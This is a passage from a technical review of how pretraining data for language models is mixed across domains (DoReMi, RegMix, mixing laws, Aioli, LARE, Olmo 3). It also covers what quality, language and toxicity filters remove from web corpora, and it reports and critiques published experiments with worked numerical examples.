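| Set by hand | 75% (0.4) | 20% (1.1) | 5% (2.5) |

Each extra percentage point of weight adds half an epoch for Wikipedia but less than a hundredth of one for web text.

The usual baselines are natural proportions, equal shares and hand-set weights. Natural proportions need no decision, but the mixture then depends on which data was easiest to collect. Equal shares, also called stratified or uniform sampling, are just as simple but can repeat a small source far too often. Most early models used hand-set weights. For example, the Pile's builders chose theirs by judgement, and Google tuned the weights for its GLaM model using benchmark results.

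### How DoReMi finds weights

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, learn the weights with two small models and no benchmarks:

1. Train a small reference model on some starting mixture.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size. At each step, draw text equally from all domains, measure how far the proxy's loss is above the reference model's in each domain, and raise the weights of the domains with the largest gaps. Multiply each domain's loss by its weight when updating the proxy.
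3. Average the weights over all training steps, and train the large model on text sampled in those proportions.

The gap in step 2 is the excess loss. It is small for a page of random characters, which has a high loss under any model, and for a page of stock phrases, which has a low one. A large gap means that the reference model has learned something the proxy hasn't yet. Xie and colleagues got lower accuracy from mixtures based on only the proxy's loss or only the reference model's.

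The formulas for k domains are

λᵢ = average over domain i's tokens of max(proxy loss − reference loss, 0)

αᵢ′ = αᵢ × e^(ηλᵢ)

new αᵢ = (1 − c) × αᵢ′ / (α₁′ + … + α_k′) + c/k

where α is the weight, η = 1 is the step size and c = 0.001 controls the smoothing. Here is one update with invented numbers:

| | Web text | Wikipedia | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current weight | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Excess loss | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
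| Weight × e^(excess loss) | 0.675 | 0.332 | 0.210 |
| Divided by the total, 1.217 | 55.5% | 27.2% | 17.3% |
| After smoothing | 55.4% | 27.3% | 17.3% |

Wikipedia loses weight even though the proxy still does worse than the reference model there, because the gap on web text is larger. Smoothing barely changes these numbers, but it matters for a domain whose weight is close to zero, since multiplication alone could never raise a weight from zero. Step 3 has to average the weights because they change a lot from one batch to the next.

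### DoReMi's results and how well they transfer

The main test of DoReMi used 280-million-parameter reference and proxy models to choose domain weights for an 8-billion-parameter model, trained on about 105 billion tokens of the Pile. DoReMi raised the weight of Pile-CC, the Pile's general web text, from 11% to 61%, and cut ArXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. Average accuracy on five tasks, mostly question answering, was 6.5 points higher than for a baseline model trained with the Pile's default weights. The DoReMi model reached the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% of the large model's compute.

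Average perplexity fell by about 21%, and it fell in all 22 domains, including those that lost most of their weight. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model needs few examples from very predictable and very unpredictable domains, while what it learns from the domains in between helps in every domain.

On the GLaM data, the weights from the first round of DoReMi performed only as well as equal shares. The team then used those weights as the starting mixture for a second round, which produced weights that performed as well as the ones Google had tuned on benchmarks. The two sets are fairly similar: DoReMi gave 51% to filtered web pages and 17% to books, while Google gave them 42% and 20%. DoReMi achieved this without using the benchmarks, though the team notes that reweighting had less effect on GLaM than on the Pile.

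The weights depend heavily on the size of the proxy. For the 8-billion-parameter model on the Pile, average loss was 1.64 with the default weights and as follows with DoReMi's:

| Proxy model | Average loss of the 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 1.53 |
| 150 million | 1.52 |
| 280 million | 1.40 |
| 1 billion | 1.54 |

All four proxy sizes led to improvements on the default, but the headline result comes from the one size that did much better than the others. The billion-parameter proxy was a worse model than an ordinary one of its size, and it gave most of the extra weight to a different web source. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that it gave Pile-CC, the largest domain in the dataset, less than 20%. The weights that two proxies gave Pile-CC therefore differed by a factor of three.

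Later tests of the published weights found smaller gains. Liu and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on 25 billion tokens each and got an average accuracy of 46.8% with DoReMi's weights and 45.1% with the default ones. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports 47.9% and 45.8% after 150 billion tokens. Neither is a strict replication, since the models were smaller, the tasks were different, and only 17 of the Pile's domains were still available. But training on Pile-CC alone gave 46.8% in the first paper and 47.8% in the second, so nearly all of DoReMi's benefit in these tests could come from using more web text.

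### Fitting a regression to many small runs

RegMix replaces DoReMi's single long proxy run with hundreds of short ones:

1. Draw random mixtures, some close to the natural proportions and some extreme.
2. Train a tiny model on each and measure the result, such as loss on one domain.
3. Fit a regression that predicts this result from the weights.
4. Predict the result for a very large number of new mixtures, and average the best 100.

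Liu and colleagues trained 512 models with a million parameters each on a billion tokens each from the Pile's 17 remaining domains. They compared a linear regression,

predicted loss = ω₀ + ω₁h₁ + … + ω_k h_k

with LightGBM, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and can capture interactions between domains. A linear formula always recommends putting everything into one domain unless something else limits the weights, because each extra point of weight has the same predicted effect.

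The team trained 64 one-billion-parameter models on different mixtures and chose loss on Pile-CC as the target because it tracked benchmark accuracy better than loss on Wikipedia or any other domain. The mixture affected accuracy considerably, with averages ranging from 43.7% to 47.9%. On LAMBADA, the best mixture scored 14.6 points higher than the worst.

These are the results for billion-parameter models, along with a second evaluation that repeats the measurement five times on a different set of tasks:

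| Mixture | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile's hand-set weights | 45.1 | 39.5 ± 0.3 |
| DoReMi | 46.8 | 41.1 ± 0.3 |
| Pile-CC only | 46.8 | 41.2 ± 0.3 |
| RegMix | 47.3 | 41.5 ± 0.2 |

RegMix clearly beat the hand-set weights, and still beat them with 7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Its lead over plain web text is small, which is not surprising because its mixture is 87% web text from Pile-CC and 6% Ubuntu chat logs, with almost nothing from GitHub or mathematics. None of the benchmarks in the table involves writing code, so they could not detect a loss in coding ability.

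Liu and colleagues estimate that the 512 small runs took about 2% of the compute needed to train a single billion-parameter model. Their figure leaves out the output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for each of 50,432 tokens. In the small models, this layer has about 13 million parameters, while the rest of the network has a million. Including it in the standard estimate raises the compute for the small runs to roughly a quarter of that for the large run, although the same small runs could be used to set the proportions for a much larger model.

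The regression ranked mixtures more accurately with 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each than with 128 models trained on 0.8 billion tokens each.

### Mixing laws

A regression with a fixed formula needs fewer runs than one that has to learn the shape of the relationship. In 2024, Ye and colleagues proposed a data mixing law that Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, write as

Lᵢ = cᵢ + bᵢ × e^(−(Aᵢ₁h₁ + Aᵢ₂h₂ + … + Aᵢₖh_k))

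where Lᵢ is the loss on domain i, cᵢ is a floor, and Aᵢⱼ measures how much training on domain j helps with domain i. For example, let the loss on Wikipedia have c = 2 and b = 1.5, with A = 2 for Wikipedia text and 0.5 for web text. The law then gives:

| Web text | Wikipedia | Exponent | Loss on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | −0.65 | 2.78 |
| 70% | 30% | −0.95 | 2.58 |
| 50% | 50% | −1.25 | 2.43 |

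Raising Wikipedia's share by 20 percentage points lowers the loss by 0.20, and raising it by another 20 lowers the loss by only 0.15. To find the best mixture, a builder fits one such formula per domain and minimises the total predicted loss. Fitting the formulas requires at least one more training run than there are domains. Chen and colleagues found that the law explains 99% of the variation in loss on average across six sets of domains.

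*BiMix* (2024) instead multiplies one factor for a domain's own share by another for the number of training steps. This is simpler but doesn't account for the benefit of training on other domains. Liu and colleagues plotted loss against each domain's own weight in their small runs and found a clear relationship for mathematics but not for most other domains.

A law fitted at one model size doesn't say whether the best mixture changes at another. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) therefore adds model size N and training tokens D. The simpler of its two forms is

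L = E + f(h) + A/N^α + B/D^β

In the additive form, only f depends on the mixture, so the same mixture is best at every size. In the other form, the mixture also affects A and B, so the best weights can shift as model size N and the amount of data D grow. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, notes that the additive form has fewer constants to fit and so is less likely to overfit.

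Papers on newer laws report better predictions. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) presents an extended linear regression whose mixtures gave lower perplexity than those from the exponential law, RegMix, BiMix and the additive law in all four test settings. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) tests its mixtures on models with up to 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active for each token, and reports higher accuracy than earlier methods with less compute.

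The best proportions are harder to predict when data is limited. Sedova and colleagues fitted laws that account for repeated data, then predicted results for a model size they had left out of the fitting. Most of the older laws failed on mixtures with scarce German text, recommending weights outside the range tested. Sedova and colleagues' own law typically misjudged the best weight by a factor of three on mixtures of high-quality and ordinary web pages, so a builder might set the weight at 10% when 30% would be best.

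### Does the ranking of mixtures survive scaling?

RegMix and most similar methods require only that the ranking of mixtures stay the same as models and token budgets grow, which Liu and colleagues call rank invariance. The methods don't have to predict a large model's loss.

The team's own evidence for the method is strong but narrow. LightGBM used million-parameter runs to predict the ranking of 64 models with a billion parameters each, and its prediction had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual ranking (1 would mean identical rankings). But the models were ranked by their loss on web text, and the random mixtures included many poor ones that are easy to tell apart from the rest, such as some with less than 5% web text. The team did not have enough compute to run the same test at 3 billion parameters.

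Benchmark scores give a less reassuring picture. For *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li and colleagues trained 96 models of 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures, with 50 billion tokens each, and checked how well shorter runs predicted their ranking:

| Tokens per short run | General tasks | Code | Mathematics | Average | Average, best quarter of mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
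| 4 billion | −0.24 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 8 billion | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 12 billion | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

Short runs ranked mixtures well for mathematics and badly for general tasks, probably because general scores differed little between mixtures. The last column matters most to a model builder, who wants to choose among good mixtures rather than avoid bad ones. In that column, even runs a quarter as long as the real training run were only moderately reliable.

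Yuan and colleagues show cases where the relative importance of two domains reversed when the amount of data grew tenfold. They also tested a mixture limited to GitHub code and Enron emails, where RegMix's weights gave 33.2% accuracy against 37.7% for hand-set ones. They attribute the lower accuracy to a failure of rank invariance, but repetition could also have contributed. The Pile contains roughly half a billion tokens of Enron emails, so at a weight of 10%, a run of 150 billion tokens would go through them at least 30 times. RegMix doesn't account for this repetition because it assumes unlimited data in every domain.

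Weights can also fail to transfer between datasets. *Chameleon* (2025) describes training a 684-million-parameter model on SlimPajama with weights that Ye and colleagues had tuned for the Pile. Those weights gave lower perplexity than Chameleon's own on ArXiv and GitHub, but higher perplexity on books (45.1 against 39.2) and Common Crawl (44.2 against 40.1).

### Learned weights against equal shares

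Chen and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of SlimPajama's sources to compare several weighting methods against equal shares. Of the methods not yet described, Skill-It measures in advance how much training on each domain helps performance on every other, and DoGE raises the weight of domains whose gradients point in the same direction as the average gradient. The table gives the change in perplexity, so negative numbers are improvements.

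| Method | Extra full training runs | Datasets improved | Average change | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying up to 10 mixtures | 10 | 4 of 6 | −0.15 | +0.49 |
| Data mixing law | 10 | 4 of 6 | +0.05 | +1.64 |
| Skill-It | one per domain | 5 of 6 | −0.24 | +0.55 |
| DoReMi | 2 | 3 of 6 | +2.00 | +6.90 |
| DoGE | 1 | 1 of 6 | +0.55 | +1.84 |
| Aioli | none | 6 of 6 | −0.27 | −0.20 |

No earlier method beat equal shares on all six datasets. Chen and colleagues show that these methods all assume either the exponential law above or a linear version of it for each short stretch of training. Both versions describe the data well, but the methods fall short because they estimate the constants badly. DoReMi, for example, in effect assumes that training on one domain never helps another.

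Aioli estimates the constants that relate domain proportions to loss during the training run. In part of each round, it trains briefly on mixtures dominated by a single domain and records how the loss on every domain changes. It then shifts weight towards the domains that reduce the losses most.

The comparison somewhat favours equal shares. It scores each model by its average perplexity with all domains weighted equally, which matches the mixture used to train the equal-shares model, whereas DoReMi aims to reduce the worst gap. The runs were also very short, at about 80 million tokens for two or three domains and 655 million for all seven. For the seven-domain case, the data mixing law was fitted to only ten runs, and it needs at least eight. Still, equal shares take no compute to choose, so any proposal should include them as a baseline.

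Results were worse when methods had to learn weights from shortened runs, as they would in practice. With all seven domains, the mixing law's weights gave a perplexity of 37.7, compared with 26.4 for equal shares. When Aioli adjusted those weights during the full run, perplexity fell to 25.7. Aioli improved on the fixed weights in 28 of 30 such tests.

Li and colleagues' larger experiment also supports taking equal shares seriously. They ranked several mixtures against their 96 reference models, averaging the ranks for general tasks, code and mathematics. Equal shares came 37th on average, RegMix with 112 short runs 38th, and their own hand-set mixture 42nd. RegMix moved mathematics from 57th to 21st but dropped general tasks from 9th to 52nd, which may be worthwhile for someone who cares about mathematics but is not an overall gain.

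### What counts as a domain

Most of these experiments use the source of a document as its domain, because the data is already labeled by source. Sources can overlap, as C4 does with Common Crawl, and they leave the largest part of a corpus undivided. For example, RegMix puts 87% of the weight on web text without distinguishing between kinds of web text.

One way to divide the web is by site. Liu and colleagues tried RegMix on 100 websites, including the Los Angeles Times archive and TechCrunch. Using 1,000 tiny models, they predicted a ranking of mixtures that had a correlation of 0.99 with the actual ranking for 60-million-parameter models. But a web corpus has millions of sites, and most are too small to be useful domains.

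*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) labels pages by content instead. Its WebOrganizer sorts every page into one of 24 topics, such as health or software development, and one of 24 formats, such as a tutorial or a product page. The team trained small classifiers to imitate a large language model's labels, as FineWeb-Edu's builders did for educational grades, and then used RegMix to set the proportions. Adjusting topics and formats together worked better than adjusting either alone.

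Their domain weights also gave better results than quality filtering alone. A filter that favours educational pages also raises the share of science and lowers the share of shopping. Setting the proportions separately lets builders correct this side effect.

Grouping documents by their embeddings avoids the need for a list of categories. Nemotron-CLIMB, developed at NVIDIA by Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025), clusters documents this way and then searches for the best mixture of clusters. The search uses rounds of 64, 32 and 16 small training runs, and each later round concentrates on the mixtures that the previous round's regression predicted would do best. The team released a filtered corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens in 20 clusters. A billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens of the final mixture scored 2% higher than Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. This is weak evidence of how much the clusters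 helped, because the two models differ in much more than their mixtures.

Clusters are harder to interpret than topics. Someone who wants more medical text can raise the weight of a health topic directly, but they would have to read samples to find the right cluster. Finer domains of any kind also require estimating more weights, and each domain has less text, so it runs out sooner.

### Cheaper ways to search

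Yuan and colleagues' method, ByDoRe, learns the weights during one proxy run, as DoReMi does. To limit swings in the weights, it learns a probability distribution over mixtures instead of a single mixture. A small network takes the current loss on each domain as input and outputs the distribution's parameters, and each batch's weights are drawn from that distribution. ByDoRe then adjusts that small network to lower loss on held-out text. The final weights are the distribution's average.

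They searched with a million-parameter proxy on 0.4 billion tokens, then trained billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens of the Pile:

| Mixture | Weight of Pile-CC | Weight of Wikipedia | Average accuracy | Search compute (10¹⁶ FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC only | 100% | 0% | 47.8 | none |
| DoReMi | 61% | 7% | 47.9 | 210 |
| RegMix | 87% | 2% | 48.2 | 307 |
| ByDoRe | 59% | 31% | 48.5 | 2.4 |

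The reduction in compute is large, but the 0.3-point gain over RegMix could be noise. The mixtures differ a lot but score similarly, which suggests that many mixtures are about equally good on these tasks. ByDoRe's 31% weight for Wikipedia means at least nine passes over it in a run of this length.

Li and colleagues' method, DeMix, avoids most proxy runs by merging models. They train a base model on 50 billion tokens of general text, then make seven copies and train each on one candidate dataset, mixed half and half with general text. To imitate a model trained on some mixture, they average the copies' parameters, weighting each copy by its dataset's share of the mixture. If a parameter is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 in three copies and the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, the merged model gets 0.25 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.49. This works only if further training changes the parameters little, and in their case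 it changed them by about 10%.

Each merged model needs benchmark tests but no training. When each copy was trained on 30 billion tokens, 112 merged models ranked mixtures about as well as 112 separately trained models (average correlation 0.81 versus 0.82). The total compute was equivalent to training on about 211 billion tokens instead of 1,344 billion. But among the best quarter of mixtures the correlation was only 0.59, and training each copy on 50 billion tokens did not improve it.

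### Changing the loss instead of the mixture

A domain's share controls both how much of its text the model sees and how strongly that text affects each update. Loss reweighting separates the two by keeping the mixture fixed and multiplying each domain's loss by a chosen factor. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 30 billion tokens, seven eighths of them general knowledge and one eighth mathematics:

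| Training | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first, then mathematics | 29.5 | 36.6 |
| Mathematics first, then knowledge | 31.8 | 0.8 |
| Mixed throughout | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| Mixed, with the loss on mathematics doubled | 32.3 | 38.6 |
| Mixed, with automatic loss weights (LARE) | 32.2 | 39.8 |

All five runs saw the same amount of each kind of text. Doubling the loss on mathematics improved both scores over the plain mixture.

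LARE sets the factors automatically, in inverse proportion to the square root of each domain's current loss. The team shows that, in a simplified classification problem, gradient noise grows with the square root of the loss, so this rule evens out the noise. Suppose mathematics makes up 12.5% of the text and knowledge the rest, and their losses are 0.5 and 2.9. The inverse square roots are 1.41 for mathematics and 0.59 for knowledge. Scaling them so that the average factor over all tokens is 1 gives 2.05 and 0.85, which raises mathematics to 26% of the weighting.

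It may seem that a builder could get the same result by raising the share of mathematics to 26%. The average update would indeed be the same for a given model, but it would come from more mathematics examples and fewer knowledge examples, so its noise would differ. The team proves that this matters in a linear regression problem with two domains that share no features:

1. Each domain's final loss depends only on its share of the batch and its learning rate. A loss factor acts as a separate learning rate for that domain.
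2. Fix a mixture and give each domain its own best learning rate.
3. Any other mixture gives one of the domains fewer examples. That domain ends with a higher loss than before, whatever learning rate the two domains share.

Therefore, no change of proportions can match the effect of separate learning rates on both domains at once. The proof assumes no transfer between domains, but transfer is a large part of why mixtures matter in language models, so the proof shows that the two controls differ but not which is more useful in practice.

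In a longer run of 240 billion tokens with a sixteenth each of mathematics and code, LARE raised GSM8K from 29.7% to 46.8% and MMLU from 34.1% to 35.0%. The model also solved 40 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, up from 29. The gains on GSM8K and HumanEval are large, but each result comes from one run, and the baseline gave mathematics very little weight. Some of the improvement might also come from a larger share of mathematics, which the team tried only in the shorter experiments.

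Loss weighting worked less well than sampling in two other experiments, which drew text equally from every domain and used loss weights as a substitute for sampling. DoReMi's billion-parameter proxy, trained with weighted losses, did worse than a model trained on text sampled with the same weights. Yuan and colleagues also found that sampling lowered validation loss faster than weighting the losses did. These results are compatible with LARE's, because LARE adds loss weights to a mixture that already has sensible proportions.

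### The procedure behind Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* describes how a full-scale project combines several of these ideas. Its developers divided their web text with WebOrganizer's 24 topics and then followed steps much like RegMix's:

1. Train many proxy models with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each, using random mixtures centred on the natural proportions.
2. For each benchmark task, fit a formula that predicts the model's loss on correct answers from the domain weights.
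3. Search for the mixture with the lowest average predicted loss, while limiting how often any domain may repeat.

The limit in step 3 addresses a weakness of RegMix, which assumes unlimited data. Predicting loss on answers instead of accuracy also makes sense for models this small.

A model's data also keeps changing during development, and repeating the whole search for every new dataset would take a lot of compute. The Olmo team therefore freezes the proportions already found, treats that mixture as a single domain, and searches only for the balance between it and the new data. If the proportions of 24 web topics are frozen, adding three new sources means estimating 4 weights instead of 27. The shortcut assumes that new data doesn't change the best balance among the old domains. That assumption could easily fail if, for example, a new collection of scientific papers made some of the science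 pages from the web redundant.

Within each topic, the team also repeats the highest-scoring pages more often, so the final mixture depends on quality scores as well as domain weights.

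## What filters remove: dialects, groups, topics and toxic text

Filters remove some people's writing far more often than others'. Researchers study this with ablations and audits, which run a filter over labelled text and count what it removes. Nearly all the evidence about social groups comes from audits, but only an ablation can show that filtering made a model worse.

### How to read a retention rate

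A group's retention rate, the share of its pages that a filter keeps, means little without the filter's overall rate. Suppose a filter keeps 10% of all pages, but 22% of one group's pages and 6% of another's. If each group wrote 1% of the original pages, the first group wrote 2.2% of the pages kept and the second wrote 0.6%.

Chance also produces differences between groups. If a filter's decisions didn't depend on the group, it would usually keep between 8% and 12% of the pages in a group of 1,000. But an audit that lists the highest and lowest keep rates among several hundred such groups will probably include a few near 7% or 13% by chance alone.

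### C4's blocklist

C4's rules drop every page that contains a word from a list of obscenities, which was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* compares C4 with a version built without the list. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged 1,400 tokens and the rest about 430, probably in part because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

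The researchers sorted 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mention a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a hand-checked sample of 50 pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless, so most of the sample was the kind of text the list targets.

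They also estimated each page's dialect:

| Dialect of English | Pages removed by the list | Share of final C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

Based on these figures, African American English would have made up only about 0.11% of the corpus even without the list. The list reduced that share, but most of the dialect's scarcity comes from earlier steps or from the web itself.

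The dialect labels are rough because they come from a word-based model trained on tweets and US census data. Some of the gap could also be circular, because the list includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed. That word could both cause a page to be labeled African American English and get it removed.

The paper predicts that models trained on C4 will perform poorly on text by and about minorities, but it did not train any models to test this prediction.

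### GPT-3's filter on school newspapers

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier and scored 910,000 articles from US high-school newspapers. They then used a regression on 968 schools to relate average scores to local conditions. With the other factors held constant, these changes went with higher scores, on a scale of 0 to 100:

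- a fully urban county instead of a fully rural one: 6.9 points
- 60% of adults with a degree instead of 20%: 2.4 points
- homes worth four times as much: 2 points

Together they come to about 11 points. A gap of that size matters under GPT-3's sampling rule, where a page scoring 0.31 is 1.8 times as likely to survive as one scoring 0.20. But the regression explains only 14% of the variation between schools, and it describes the area around a school, not the students who wrote the articles.

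Topic had much larger effects. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

The scores also did not match other judgments of quality. News sites that fact-checkers rate as unreliable scored about as well as reliable ones. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the score had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades, and the essay question predicted the score far better than the grade did. The classifier gave Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays lower scores than fan fiction. This is good evidence that the classifier measures resemblance to its reference text, and later work on Wikipedia-style rewriting suggests the same.

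### Ten filters on the same websites

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extracted website owners' interests, occupations and locations from the "about" pages of 10.3 million sites. They then ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. For filters that give scores, they examined which topics were kept most often when only the top 10% of pages remained, and which were removed most often when the bottom 10% were cut.

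| Filter | Best-kept topic (10% is neutral) | Most-removed topic (10% is neutral) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, GPT-3's reference text | news and media, 27% | homes, 21% |
| Classifier, pages linked from Reddit | news and media, 32% | real estate, 20% |
| Classifier, Wikipedia | research and universities, 26% | cleaning services, 22% |
| Perplexity, Wikipedia (as in CCNet) | law, 24% | women's fashion, 24% |
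| fastText's English score | blogs, 22% | women's fashion, 21% |

The filters' effects on occupations followed their effects on topics. The Reddit-based classifier kept 43% of game developers' pages and put 31% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth. The two Wikipedia-based filters had a rank correlation of only 0.38 across topics. CCNet's perplexity score behaved more like an English detector, and its tail contained many shop pages made up of product names.

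The Gopher rules removed 47% of women's fashion pages and 19% of legal ones. They also removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', although Lucy and colleagues had expected filters to favour organisations, which can afford editors. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

Location mattered most for the language filters. CLD2, the detector used for the Pile, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Topic explains part of this difference, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites are in a cluster about industrial equipment. But after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length, Asian pages still got the lowest scores from every language detector. Some pages contained a translation alongside the English, and on others the detectors mistook names of people, places and products for another language.

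The dataset probably understates this loss, because it includes only pages that fastText scored as more likely English than not. The study also tests each filter separately, whereas real pipelines apply several in a row. Not every removal is harmful, since some owners would rather keep their pages out of training data.

### Who QuRating keeps

Wettig and colleagues ran QuRating on the same websites, keeping 10% of the pages. These are some of the retention rates for the required-expertise rating:

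| Group | Sampling, τ = 2 | Top-k |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral fellows | 22% | 66% |
| Online shops | 7% | 2% |
| Florists | 7% | 1% |
| People who call themselves "momma" | 6% | 1% |
| Sites from Central Asia | 11% | 20% |
| Sites from North America | 10% | 9% |

Several conventionally female roles scored poorly on this rating and on facts and trivia. Filtering by the latter kept 6% of manicurists' pages. Retention rates differed less between regions. With sampling, they were between 8% and 13% for every region that the paper lists as most or least favoured.

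Which groups lose the most text depends on the selection criterion. With sampling by writing style, wedding planners had a high retention rate, at 16%, while YouTubers and hackers had a low one, at 8%. With top-k selection by expertise, the rate for wedding planners rounded to 0%. A rating meant to find difficult text should favour researchers, so their high rate isn't an error in the rater, but it becomes a problem if a builder uses that rating as a general measure of quality.

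### What happened to trained models

The audits don't show whether a model gets worse at the subjects a filter removes. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) come closest to testing this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They took a version of C4 made without its blocklist, applied quality or toxicity filters of different strengths, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each filtered version. The quality filter was a classifier that Google had used for its own models. The toxicity filter was Perspective API, a service that scores text for insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity groups. They then fine-tuned each model on question-answering tasks and compared its scores with those of a model trained on the full dataset.

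| What the filter removed | Text kept | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-quality text, loosest setting | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest-quality text, stricter | 73% | +1.2% |
| Lowest-quality text, strictest | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest-quality text | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic text, loosest setting | 98% | +0.2% |
| Most toxic text, stricter | 76% | −2.0% |
| Most toxic text, strictest | 61% | −2.7% |
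| Least toxic text | 92% | +1.7% |

Longpre and colleagues suggest that toxicity filtering may have lowered scores simply because it left less text to train on. That can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that removed about as much text improved scores.

Toxicity filters made models less likely to write toxic text but worse at recognising it, which matters for content moderation. Removing the least toxic text instead gave the best recognition on every test set. Quality filters improved recognition by about 2%, but also made models produce more toxic text. Part of the reason may be that toxic documents had higher quality scores on average than non-toxic ones. Books, for instance, are well edited but contain a lot of swearing and sex. Removing the books from the Pile made models write less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it.

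The same experiments show why audits predict harm poorly. The quality classifier gave academic and biomedical text low scores, yet the loosest filter improved models' results on academic and biomedical questions by over 6%. The classifier gave books high scores, but every filter setting made models worse at questions about books, by up to 6.7%. A filter that removes much of the text on a subject may still leave the most useful pages. Small differences in these results could be noise, and none of the tests measured performance on a dialect or for a social group.

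Educational filtering raised perplexity on social media text in the FineWeb-Edu experiments, which is some direct evidence of harm. Much informal and dialect writing appears on social media, but this result doesn't separate the effect of dialect from that of other features of the text.

### Toxic text with later correction

Developers rarely release a model straight from pretraining, so its final behaviour also depends on later correction. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model needs a clear internal representation of toxicity before developers can cleanly suppress its toxic output.

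Their argument starts from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its internal vectors. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each v is a vector of length 1. Suppose the direction for toxicity is (1, 0) and the one for medical terms is (0.8, 0.6). Their overlap is 0.8, so pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from medical terms. In a toy model with 12 patterns and four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled when the training data contained more of it.

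For the main experiment, they trained two one-billion-parameter models on each mixture of about 20 billion tokens of C4 and a varying amount of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. Besides a polite prompt, they tried steering, which shifts the model's internal values away from the toxic direction while it writes, and DPO, which tunes the model on preferred and rejected answers. The table gives Perspective API's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, which concern minority groups, and from RealToxicityPrompts, which are likely to draw out toxic text.

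| Training text and correction | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
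| C4 only, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the model trained with 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering or DPO, it was less toxic at almost the same loss. This advantage was less consistent with heavier steering. At a loss of about 2.87, the 4chan model did better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. Its lowest toxicity scores came with a loss of 3.23, which means 84% higher perplexity than the same model had without steering.

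Li and colleagues call their answer to whether builders should filter toxic text "definitive", which goes too far. They tested one small model size and one extreme source, and they tried only six shares of that source, of which 10% was best for steering. The gain from ordinary instruction fine-tuning was under 3 points. Steering cut the success rate of 200 adversarial prompts to 38.5% for the 4chan model and 46% for the C4 model, a difference that could easily be chance.

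The approach also depends on the correction staying in place, because anyone who gets the uncorrected model has a more toxic one than filtering would have produced. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) had already found that further pretraining on other text made models less toxic when they wrote without a prompt, but that they could still produce toxic text when given one.

### Languages other than English

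Many filtering rules written for English fail in other languages. The Gopher rules require common English words, which a Polish page won't have. C4 keeps only lines that end in certain punctuation marks, and these don't include the vertical bar that traditionally ends a Hindi sentence. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so rules that count words need a separate program to split the text into words.

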